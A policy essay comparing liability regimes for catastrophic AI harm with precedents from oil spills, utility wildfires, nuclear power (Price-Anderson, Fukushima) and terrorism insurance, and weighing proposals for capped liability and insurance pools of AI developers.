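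By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion. That figure includes the cleanup and fines, which the $75 million cap never limited, but the first program for victims' claims alone paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses, more than 80 times the cap. A later settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states was worth up to $20.8 billion.

The Oil Pollution Act expressly allows fishermen and hotel owners to claim lost profits from a spill even if the oil did not touch their property. A law on AI could do the same for shops that lose sales when a payment network fails. The ARCH Act covers disruption of critical infrastructure but doesn't specify whether businesses could recover lost profits.

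People who became ill after the spill fared much worse. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that courts had dismissed all but a handful of about 4,800 lawsuits over health problems, in many cases because the plaintiffs could not prove that the spill had made them ill. They would have had to prove this under strict liability too.

BP could pay because it was very large compared with the harm. It was worth about $180 billion before the spill and had earned nearly $17 billion the previous year. It sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and spread its payments to governments over many years. The case shows that a rich company can survive claims far above a statutory cap. It is weaker evidence that unlimited liability makes companies careful, because BP took its risks while the cap was in force.

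### PG&E and the California wildfire fund

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), northern California's main power company, already faced something close to the rule Weil wants. California courts hold utilities liable for property damage their equipment causes, even if they were not careless, and there was no cap. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission line and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

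PG&E did not replace the hook in time, even though it faced unlimited strict liability. One reason may be that regulators decide what a utility can charge, and PG&E could hope to pass some of the damages on to its customers. An AI developer in a competitive market would find that harder.

PG&E had been worth roughly $36 billion before a series of fires in 2017. In January 2019 it filed for bankruptcy, citing more than $30 billion in potential wildfire liabilities. It settled the claims for $25.5 billion, of which insurers received $11 billion and local governments $1 billion. The remaining $13.5 billion was for about 70,000 individual victims, but PG&E paid half of it in its own shares, so their compensation depended partly on its share price. By 2024 the trust that managed the money had paid them about 70 percent of the value of their approved claims.

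California kept the liability rule but changed who pays. In July 2019, legislators created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, half from the shareholders of the state's three large private utilities and half from their customers. A participating utility covers roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year, mainly through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. If the utility acted unreasonably, it must repay the fund, but usually only up to a limit. Claims from the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles, which killed 19 people in January 2025, threatened to use up the fund. Legislators agreed to add another $18 billion that September, again split between shareholders and customers.

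BP and PG&E both faced claims in the tens of billions of dollars, but BP had far more assets. A developer with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand would be closer to BP's position after a $50 billion accident, if it had not already spent the money. After a $500 billion accident, its victims would fare worse than PG&E's did.

### Would it deter useful development and open release?

Many critics worry that unlimited liability would stop developers from building useful systems. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, has asked how liability rules can avoid stifling genuine research and innovative uses of AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would apply product liability law to AI, asserts that accountability encourages safe innovation without preventing it, but the bill's rule is milder than strict liability without a cap. Other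 industries provide some evidence of how liability affects innovation.

Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that American manufacturers introduced more new products as their liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, but fewer when the costs were very high. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patenting of new medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits over jaw implants alarmed plastics suppliers. These suppliers had earned little from implants and could easily stop selling to implant makers. Frontier developers also supply many other businesses, and they too might withdraw from uses with high risks and low revenue, such as some medical ones, though they would be less likely to withdraw from their main business.

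Unlimited liability might also shift risky work to companies with fewer assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A very small company can't afford to train a frontier model, but a startup can raise enough money for training and have very little left to pay victims.

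The objection is most convincing for open release. Weil's claim that a worthwhile product can earn enough to cover its risks assumes that the developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose an open model is worth $500 million a year to its users and exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $100 million, but earns its developer only $20 million. Releasing it would benefit society, yet a developer that had to pay for the harm would keep it private. The ARCH Act's five-year limit and foreseeability requirement reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Defenders of strict liability can reply that victims should not subsidize everyone else's free software. If open models are worth that much to the public, the state could subsidize them or pay part of the damages.

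## Capped liability and a shared industry pool: the nuclear model

The American nuclear industry has worked under nearly the opposite arrangement since 1957. Operators must carry insurance and help pay for accidents at one another's reactors, and in exchange the law limits what they can owe. This provides far more money for victims than most single companies could pay, but someone else must bear any harm above the limit.

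### The bargain of 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the federal government's monopoly on nuclear reactors by allowing private companies to own and run them. Few companies were eager to start, because a serious accident, though unlikely, could lead to claims far beyond any insurance they could buy. In March 1957 WASH-740, a government study, estimated that the worst case would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage.

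Insurers were wary too, because they had almost no reactor accidents to learn from and few reactors across which to spread the risk. In 1956 a group of them formed a pool that offered $60 million of cover, with each member paying a fixed share of any claim. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, according to a draft report to Congress attached to *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), in which Christopher Hanson, then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, voted to approve the draft. But $60 million was still less than 1 percent of the property damage in the worst case.

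Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability. An executive of General Electric, which built reactors, testified in 1957. Suppliers had particular reason to worry, because a supplier might earn a modest sum on one component and then face claims from a whole region. These witnesses all stood to gain from a limit, so their testimony doesn't prove that they would have stayed out, but Congress limited liability rather than risk it.

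The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, required the operator of a large reactor to buy the $60 million of insurance. The government agreed to pay the next $500 million of claims for a yearly fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of the reactor's thermal capacity. Neither the operator nor its suppliers were liable for anything beyond that $560 million total, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. The total would cover a moderate accident, but only about 8 percent of the property losses in WASH-740's worst case.

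### Two layers of money and a cap

Congress has since replaced the government's $500 million with money from the industry. The present scheme applies to reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States.

The first layer is a private insurance policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a summary from July 2025, gives the required amount as $500 million per site, regardless of the number of reactors. The premium averages about $1.5 million a year. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, issues all these policies. It describes the $500 million as a single limit for the policy's lifetime, so claims from one accident leave less for the next.

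The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which operators owe only after an accident. If claims exceed $500 million, the operators share the excess equally among all their reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* limits each reactor's share to $158.026 million per accident, and to $24.714 million in any one year. The commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, including a closed one in California that still takes part. Their operators could owe just over $15 billion in total. If claims and legal costs exceed that, the operators owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor.

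The liability cap is simply the sum of these amounts:

$500 million + 95 × ($158.026 million + $7.901 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

No court can make the industry pay more than this total for a single accident. In 2019 the American total, then $13.4 billion, was larger than the private money available in the next ten countries combined. China, which was building reactors faster than any other country, required only $48 million.

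Retrospective premiums avoid the difficulty that insurers faced in the 1950s, because nobody has to calculate the probability of a disaster or set aside $15 billion in case one occurs. But the amount available depends on how many companies are still in the business, and each reactor that leaves the pool lowers the cap by $166 million. In 1988 the cap was worth $15.9 billion in 2019 dollars. By 2020 it had lost about 16 percent of its real value, even though Congress and the commission had repeatedly raised the premium per reactor.

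The pool probably could not exist without a cap. At a Senate hearing in 2002, John Quattrochi of American Nuclear Insurers suggested that very few utilities would accept unlimited joint responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country. A company can estimate and limit the risk at its own reactor, but it has much less control over the reactors of 30 other companies. This argument supports limiting what each member owes for other members' accidents, but it does not justify the same limit for the company that caused the accident.

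### How a $10 billion accident would be paid

Suppose an accident at one reactor leads to $10 billion in claims and legal costs. The site's insurance policy pays the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to $100 million each.

Because of the yearly limit, the operators would pay in installments. In each of the first four years they would owe $24.714 million per reactor, or about $2.35 billion a year and $9.39 billion over the four years. In the fifth year they would pay the last $1.1 million per reactor. If an accident used up the full $158 million per reactor, they would pay it in seven installments.

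Victims might not have to wait that long. If the yearly limit leaves too little to pay valid claims, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires the commission to ask Congress for an advance or, where Congress has approved it, to borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums would repay the money. The commission can also pay on behalf of an operator that defaults and recover the money from the operator's property or revenue. The government therefore lends to the pool, but the industry still owes the $9.5 billion.

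The yearly limit is meant to keep an accident at one company from bankrupting others. A study of operators' 2018 accounts, included in the draft that Hanson approved, found that operators could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor each year. Above $50 million, smaller companies and companies with several reactors might be unable to pay.

If a court found that claims might exceed the cap, total payments could not pass 15 percent of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, without its approval. The court would normally approve more only under a plan that divided the money fairly and reserved some for illnesses that might appear years later. Without these rules, the people who filed first could use up the fund.

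The operator whose reactor failed would owe the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else, which is 1 percent of the damage. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if none of its own had failed. This gives operators a strong reason to care about each other's safety, and after Three Mile Island they set up a body to inspect one another's plants. But liability to the public gives each operator only a weak financial reason to make its own plant safer.

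Under this scheme, victims of the $50 billion accident caused by a firm with $1 billion in assets would have $16.3 billion to claim from instead of $1 billion. The firm, if it had one reactor, would owe $166 million instead of everything it owned. But it would also have lost its reactor, and an operator's own losses can be very large. Cleaning up after Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers spent on the public's claims. An AI developer might lose customers and reputation after an accident, but it would still have its model and its computers.

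### What Congress has promised

The federal government effectively stopped insuring large commercial reactors against the worst accidents in 1982. Many descriptions of Price-Anderson suggest that it still insures them, and even the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) states that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission indemnifies reactor operators against damages above the limit.

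In 1975 Congress began to phase out the government's $500 million indemnity (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 94-197* (1975)). The act introduced retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor and left the cap at $560 million, so each new reactor reduced the government's share. When the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the $400 million in premiums and $160 million in private insurance together reached the cap, leaving nothing for the government to pay. Senator John Tunney had argued in 1975 that federal indemnity was meant to give a young industry time to establish a safety record and become rich enough to carry its own risks.

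The law now caps operators' liability, and nobody has a standing duty to pay claims above the cap. But the law says that Congress will review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public." If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president must within 90 days send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Senate would then consider the plan under rules that limit debate to ten hours.

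This is a serious political commitment, but victims could not enforce it in court, and a later Congress could decide to pay less. The law also expressly leaves Congress free to raise the money through a new charge on reactor operators rather than from taxpayers, so the cap limits only what operators owe through lawsuits.

The difference matters because some accidents could exceed the cap. Operators estimate the off-site economic cost of severe accidents when they apply to renew their licenses. The draft gives the most expensive case for each of eight reactors, ranging from $6 billion at a rural site in New York State to $57 billion at Fermi 2, between Detroit and Toledo. For four of the eight, the cost was well above today's $16.3 billion cap. The operators estimated that each of these accidents had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year.

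True federal indemnity does survive for smaller reactors and some other nuclear activities:

| Activity | Required private cover | Federal indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactors of 100 megawatts or more | $500 million per site, plus retrospective premiums | None |
| Smaller power reactors | $4.5 million to $74 million | $486 million to $500 million |
| Reactors at universities and other nonprofit educational institutions | None | Up to $500 million, after the first $250,000 |
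| Plants that make plutonium fuel | $200 million | $360 million |
| Department of Energy contractors | Whatever the department requires, if anything | Up to $16.6 billion |

The contractors' indemnity is by far the largest. These contractors run federal sites, including nuclear weapons laboratories, and the government would pay for an accident even if a contractor had been careless. The Department of Energy can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, but it cannot fine a nonprofit more than its management fee.

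The 100-megawatt threshold can also lead to very different liability rules for plants of similar capacity. NuScale Power has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Each reactor falls below the threshold, so the Congressional Research Service concludes that one policy of at most $74 million would cover all six and that total liability would be capped at $560 million. A single large reactor of about the same combined capacity would have to join the $16.3 billion scheme.

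### Who can be sued, and what victims must prove

Price-Anderson makes the reactor's operator responsible for covering claims, but lets victims sue others. If a defective pump causes an accident, for example, a court can hold the pump's manufacturer liable, but the money comes from the operator's insurance and then from the pool. Lawyers call this economic channelling. At Three Mile Island, the cover extended to the plant's owners and to every company that had supplied its design, equipment, engineering or maintenance.

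Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, under which only the operator is liable and victims cannot successfully sue a supplier such as a pump manufacturer. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made this an international rule. Both drew on Price-Anderson, but the United States uses economic channelling, which interferes less with personal injury law, a matter mostly for the states. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, took effect in 2015 and includes a clause that let the United States join without changing its system. Its members would contribute up to about $57 million after an American accident, a very small amount compared with the cap.

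Victims receive much the same payment under either kind of channelling, and they do not have to find out which company was at fault before they are paid. Insurers like channelling because without it each supplier would want its own policy. The pool would then have to divide its limited capacity among those policies, and one accident could trigger dozens of them at once. The drawback is that a supplier whose carelessness injures the public pays none of the compensation. It still has to answer to its customers and regulators, and in the United States a court may find it at fault, but these are weaker incentives than having to pay for the damage.

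Price-Anderson did not impose strict liability when it passed in 1957, so victims in many states would have had to prove negligence. Congress changed this in 1966 for any "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," meaning an accident that the commission finds has released substantial radiation off-site and has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage there. After such an accident, operators and their insurers must waive most of their legal defenses. They cannot argue that they took reasonable care, that the victim was careless or that a government body or charity is immune from lawsuits. They also cannot argue that a claim is too old if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

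Victims must still prove their injury or property damage, its cost, and that the radiation caused it. Causation can be very hard to prove for cancer, which may appear decades after exposure and has many other causes. The waiver also matters less now because nearly all states have since adopted strict liability for nuclear accidents.

### Three Mile Island and the record since

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but two days later the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living within five miles to leave. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of that advice. They advanced money for food, lodging and transportation without waiting for anyone to prove fault, and asked families to return what they didn't spend. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also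 reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

The lawsuits took much longer. In 1981 the insurers agreed to a $25 million settlement, mainly for residents and businesses that had lost money. Nearly 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation, but their claims failed because they could not prove that the accident had exposed them to a harmful dose. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers spent about $71 million in total, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, $140 million of private cover was available at the time, so about half was left.

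Three Mile Island shows that prearranged insurance can get emergency money to people within days. But between 1957 and 2018, American Nuclear Insurers and its predecessors spent more on legal and other expenses than on compensation, about $371 million against $151 million. Ten class actions account for $291 million of the expenses. The totals cover claims from 243 alleged incidents, including some under policies that Price-Anderson did not require. Most claims came either from workers after a single exposure or from members of the public who blamed routine emissions within legal limits. The insurers say that many claims had no scientific basis and that courts need time to establish this. Their explanation is plausible for the claims about routine emissions, but they were the party contesting those claims.

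No accident has ever exhausted the first layer, so the operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium to compensate the public. The Act has cost taxpayers almost nothing, as its supporters point out, but mostly because there has been no large American accident. Its low cost so far is weak evidence of whether operators would pay promptly, whether Congress would advance the money or what Congress would do for victims above the cap.

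Congress has renewed the Act each time it was due to expire, usually for 10 to 20 years. The 2021 draft recommended another 10, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as old reactors closed and new designs appeared. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The industry outgrew federal indemnity within 25 years, as intended, but the cap on its liability has lasted nearly 70. Critics regard the cap as an unjustified subsidy, while the industry still considers it a precondition for building new reactors.

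### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japanese law makes a reactor's operator strictly liable for all the damage, with no cap, and nobody else can be liable. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a market value of about $40 billion before the accident. The law required it to arrange cover of only 120 billion yen, a little over $1 billion.

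Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A broader estimate of more than $200 billion also includes costs such as replacing the electricity from reactors that Japan shut down. TEPCO could not have paid either amount by itself. The law excuses an operator if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the accident, but the government did not accept that this disaster qualified.

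Two months after the accident, TEPCO accepted a government rescue. The government set up an institution to fund TEPCO's compensation payments, financed by contributions from Japan's nuclear power companies and by government bonds worth 5 trillion yen, then about $60 billion. In return, TEPCO had to cut its costs, cooperate with an investigation of its management and agree to no upper limit on compensation. The state took majority control of the company in 2012.

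Japan thus had to improvise much of what Price-Anderson arranges in advance. Other power companies helped pay for an accident they had not caused, and the state advanced money that the industry was to repay over decades. But because TEPCO's liability had no limit, victims kept their legal claims no matter how much had already been paid. The government had to keep the company solvent so that it could go on paying.

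Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could strike the site, far higher than its defenses could withstand, but management put off building better ones. The managers may have doubted the calculation, or assumed that the state would never let Tokyo's power company fail. Either way, liability beyond what the company could pay was not enough, and a regulator needed to require a higher sea wall.

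Under American law, the industry's liability for a similar accident would depend on whether a court treated it as one incident or several. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for three reactors at one site by treating each meltdown as a separate incident with its own round of retrospective premiums. If a court decided that the meltdowns were a single incident because one tsunami caused them all, the limit would be $16.3 billion, and victims with $90 billion in losses would have to ask Congress for the other $74 billion.

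## Proposals for an insurance pool of AI developers

Japan set up its nuclear insurance pool only after the Fukushima accident, when TEPCO needed a rescue. Several authors want AI developers to join something like the American nuclear scheme before a disaster happens. They agree that developers should carry insurance and that others should help pay for the largest losses, but they disagree about how much of that help should come from other developers and how much from the state.

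### Trout's case for capped liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes rules modeled closely on nuclear law. A developer would be strictly liable to third parties for a "critical AI occurrence," an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The developer would owe damages only up to a cap and would have to carry insurance against these claims.

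Trout puts liability on developers because they can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else. As a model becomes more autonomous, the business running it has less control over it. Making the developer the only party liable also reduces legal and insurance costs, as channelling liability does for nuclear power.

Trout points out that every company's liability is already capped in practice, because no court can collect more than the company owns. If the legal cap is well above that amount and the company must insure up to it, the company stands to pay more than it would under unlimited liability.

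Without insurance, the firm with $1 billion in assets expects to lose only $1 million a year from its 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion accident, because it can't lose more than its assets. With a $20 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to that amount, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $20 million a year. The firm would take the $10 million precaution if the insurer waived the premium in return, because the precaution costs less.

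In this example, the entire effect comes from the insurance requirement, because with a cap and no insurance the firm would still lose at most $1 billion. The cap is meant to make the insurance sellable, since Trout expects premiums for such large and uncertain risks to be prohibitive without one.

The same cap would have the opposite effect on a rich developer. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a $20 billion cap would cut what it could owe for a $50 billion accident to $20 billion. The cap would have to be hundreds of billions of dollars to exceed what the richest developers own, and no insurer sells close to that much coverage. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. The paper gives no evidence for that figure, and strict liability is partly meant to reduce activities that aren't worth their risks.

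Trout also wants the insurance to be compulsory because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Every year, they would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) narrows the requirement to a few major developers and to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialized insurer would cover all of these developers. They could not use a pure captive, an insurer that is owned by one company and covers only that company, because the company would effectively be insuring itself.

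### Four designs

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a scheme similar to Price-Anderson for a wide range of AI technology, including self-driving cars and risk-management tools in health care. Nuclear operators all owe the same retrospective premium per reactor, but AI products differ far more than reactors do, so Henson develops a pricing model for them. A broad scheme would have many contributors, which makes ordinary losses more predictable. The scheme would help less with a frontier model whose worst accident could cost more than all the other members' accidents combined.

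*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on frontier developers in its discussion of catastrophes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures and certifies AI agents, led the report. It outlines three layers of cover: private insurers pay first, developers pay next through an insurer they own together, and the government pays the rest. CSIS puts the private layer at roughly $500 million and the industry fund in the low tens of billions. The report labels the proportions in its diagram as illustrative, so these sizes are a starting point for discussion.

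Catastrophe bonds could add to the private money. Investors in such a bond receive high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The issuer holds that capital in a trust from the start, which guarantees that it is available but makes the bonds expensive. They provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

The report bases its case for a government layer on the economic aftermath of a disaster as well as on compensation for victims. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers suddenly withdrew and businesses stopped using AI. They also assume the government would step in even without a prior commitment. If it committed beforehand, it could demand something in return, such as security requirements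 or a premium. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

In a paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen recommends similar layers, with the industry's share coming from retrospective premiums as in the nuclear scheme. Congress would prepare the federal backstop now but introduce it in stages, after using a national database of AI incidents and a map of what insurers exclude to estimate how large it needed to be. Allen argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turned out not to need it. His argument doesn't account for the possibility that the promise of a backstop would lead developers and insurers to take more risk, even if the government never had to pay.

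Waiting for data also has a drawback, because a database of small incidents may be of little use in estimating the losses from a disaster that has never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Congress could use those estimates to draft a backstop before it had a record of losses, although they would be much less certain than estimates based on actual losses.

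Both the AIUC report and Allen's paper describe the nuclear scheme as having a layer of government cover above the industry's, but for large reactors that layer ended in 1982. A binding federal layer for AI would therefore be more generous than current nuclear law. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) goes further by limiting the industry pool to recurring, non-catastrophic losses and having federally backed reinsurance cover rare disasters. Unless the government charged a realistic price for that reinsurance, developers would pay only for accidents they can already afford, leaving taxpayers to pay for the rest.

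The fourth design is a mutual insurer, which belongs to the companies it insures. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged members to build in brick in a crowded city of wooden houses, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier developers set up their own mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research.

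In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of joint body, in which the industry would pay for independent experts to test models under federal oversight, much as brokerage firms fund their own regulator, Finra, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). If that body approved a dangerous model, the other developers would not owe anything for the damage, so they would have less reason to want strict standards than the members of a mutual, who would have to pay the claims.

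The AIUC report's main precedent for a mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which power companies own. It mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of outages, while other insurers and the retrospective premiums cover harm to the public. Shipowners' mutuals, which insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, are a closer match because they pay claims by outsiders. However, they spread those claims over thousands of ships.

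| Design | What developers would pay | When they would pay | What the state would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henson | A price based on a model of AI risk | In advance, as premiums | Backing for the insurance, and oversight |
| Trout and colleagues | Premiums for about $500 million of private cover, then a share of a fund in the low tens of billions | Mostly in advance through a mutual, possibly with more after an accident | Payment of losses above the industry's layer, in return for conditions |
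| CSIS | Similar amounts | Premiums in advance, the industry's share after an accident | A backstop above the industry's layer, introduced in stages |
| Dattani | Contributions to an insurer they own | At least partly in advance, since an insurer needs capital | No payment needed for the mutual itself, though a backstop could sit above it |

Some of these authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for AIUC. The July report's 37 authors also include employees of the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, which could gain business from an insurance requirement. Others work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could gain from a cap or a backstop. The report notes that not all of its authors endorse every claim. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, sponsored Allen's paper, which recommends licensing them. Trout was still an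 independent researcher when the 2024 paper favored a cap and compulsory insurance, so Trout's commercial interest doesn't fully explain the position.

### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would require a developer that caused a catastrophe to pay first, and the other frontier developers to share any damages it could not pay. The proposal is based on American insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of one that has failed. It differs from the nuclear scheme, in which the company responsible for an accident pays no more per reactor than any other company.

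In the $50 billion accident, the firm with $1 billion in assets would lose everything and its rivals would owe the other $49 billion. Before the accident, the rivals' expected loss would be $49 million a year. The $10 million precaution would remove that loss, so they would have good reason to press the firm to take the precaution, or even to pay for it themselves. Under ordinary liability, nobody in the industry has that incentive.

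Friedman also expects developers to share tools for controlling AI systems. Such tools are hard to profit from because competitors can copy them. But if developers had to pay for each other's disasters, giving a useful tool to a rival would reduce their own expected costs. They might form a mutual insurer to spread those costs, as many large American law firms have done.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, so that a safer company would owe less. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these mostly measure company size. A developer that doubled its safety spending would owe as much as before, and one that grew would owe more even if it had become safer. The formula would need to include evidence of precautions, which is harder to collect and easier to dispute.

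A developer might also take less care if it expected its rivals to help pay. The simplest safeguard is to make the developer exhaust its own resources before its rivals owe anything. Friedman is reluctant to require this in every case, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or might sell its technology to someone less careful. Alternatives include setting a fixed threshold for the damages and treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay. Any exception for valuable companies would be risky, since the largest developers could all claim to deserve it.

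Shared residual liability also depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If the victims could not prove negligence, or suffered only financial losses that American courts do not compensate, there would be no unpaid judgment for the other developers to cover. Shared residual liability would therefore work better alongside strict liability than under existing law.

Unlimited sharing could bankrupt careful developers because of a reckless one. The nuclear insurers' representative raised much the same objection in 2002. Guaranty associations avoid this problem by limiting what they charge each insurer in a year, usually to 1 or 2 percent of its premiums. A similar annual limit for AI would protect the other developers but make victims wait for payment. If total contributions were also capped, some damages would remain unpaid.

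### The terrorism insurance program

The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused about $42 billion of property damage in today's money. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and stopped major construction projects. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the losses.

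Under the terms that Congress renewed in 2019, the government pays only if an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the previous year from the types of insurance the program covers. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent of the claims and the insurer pays 20 percent. Neither has to pay for losses above a total of $100 billion in a year.

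Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in premiums faces $2.2 billion in claims. It would pay the first $200 million and then $400 million of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $600 million. The government would pay the other $1.6 billion.

The Treasury later recovers money through a surcharge on business insurance policies nationwide. After a small or moderate attack, it must collect 140 percent of what it paid, or $2.24 billion in this example if no other insurer had losses. After a larger attack, the amount it must recover depends on how much insurers have paid. Once they have paid more than a threshold of over $40 billion, the Treasury can choose whether to recover anything.

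Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's backing, so they have less reason to limit how many buildings they insure near a likely target. But the phrase oversimplifies the repayment rules. After a moderate attack, other businesses would repay the Treasury substantially more than it spent, so the subsidy would come from them. Taxpayers would be most exposed after a very large attack. The government paid no claims in the program's first 20 years, so the program's low cost, like the nuclear scheme's, is poor evidence of how it would handle a disaster.

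Terrorism insurance also differs from liability insurance for developers in whom it protects. It mostly covers businesses against harm that terrorists do to them, so subsidizing it does not benefit the people who cause the harm. A similar program for AI would subsidize the companies whose systems caused the harm, and a surcharge on all business insurance would make businesses that had no part in developing AI help pay for it. The case for such a program is stronger for businesses that only use AI, because they have little control over a flaw in a developer's model and may need insurance to stay in business.

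Allen prefers the nuclear template mainly because developers would have to put in their own money before the government did, but the same paper also calls for a backstop like the terrorism program. In the $50 billion accident, the industry might pay roughly the first $20 billion under the nuclear template, while a terrorism-style program could leave most of the cost with the government and other policyholders.

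### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The operators of 95 reactors would share the costs of an American nuclear accident, while an AI pool might have only about five members. If five developers contributed equally to a $25 billion fund, each would owe $5 billion. Spread over seven years, the longest that nuclear operators could take to pay their full share, that would be about $700 million a year. The richest developers could pay this, but it might ruin a smaller one. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $6.25 billion each.

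A small pool would weaken a developer's reason to be careful less than a large one would. In a pool of five, the developer responsible would pay 20 percent of the loss, compared with the 1 percent that a single nuclear reactor's operator pays. Five companies can also watch each other more easily than thirty can. But the pool might not include every dangerous developer. A large reactor needs a license to run in the United States, while a model from another country can do harm there even if its developer has never paid into an American pool.

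Failures are also more likely to affect many users at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. A pool of developers could handle one model failing at thousands of businesses, because only one member would be responsible and the others could help pay. It would do much worse if several members' models failed for the same reason, which the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest could happen.

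The members could also run short of money at the same time. Investors might abandon the whole industry after one company's disaster, just when the other developers had to pay for it. Japan's power companies faced something similar after Fukushima, when they had to contribute to TEPCO's rescue while their own reactors stood idle. Retrospective premiums are least reliable in this situation, because the members who promised them may not be able to pay. A fund that developers paid into beforehand would be more reliable, although it would tie up money they would rather spend on computing power.

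American power companies traditionally served separate regions, so they could help each other with safety without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Friedman argues that sharing liability would make them less willing to cut corners to get ahead. It may stop them from skipping cheap precautions that their rivals also take. But an expected contribution of a few million dollars a year toward the cost of other companies' accidents would hardly slow a developer that thought releasing a model first was worth $100 billion. Developers would also be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers inspect their most valuable technology, so a mutual would probably need its own inspectors.

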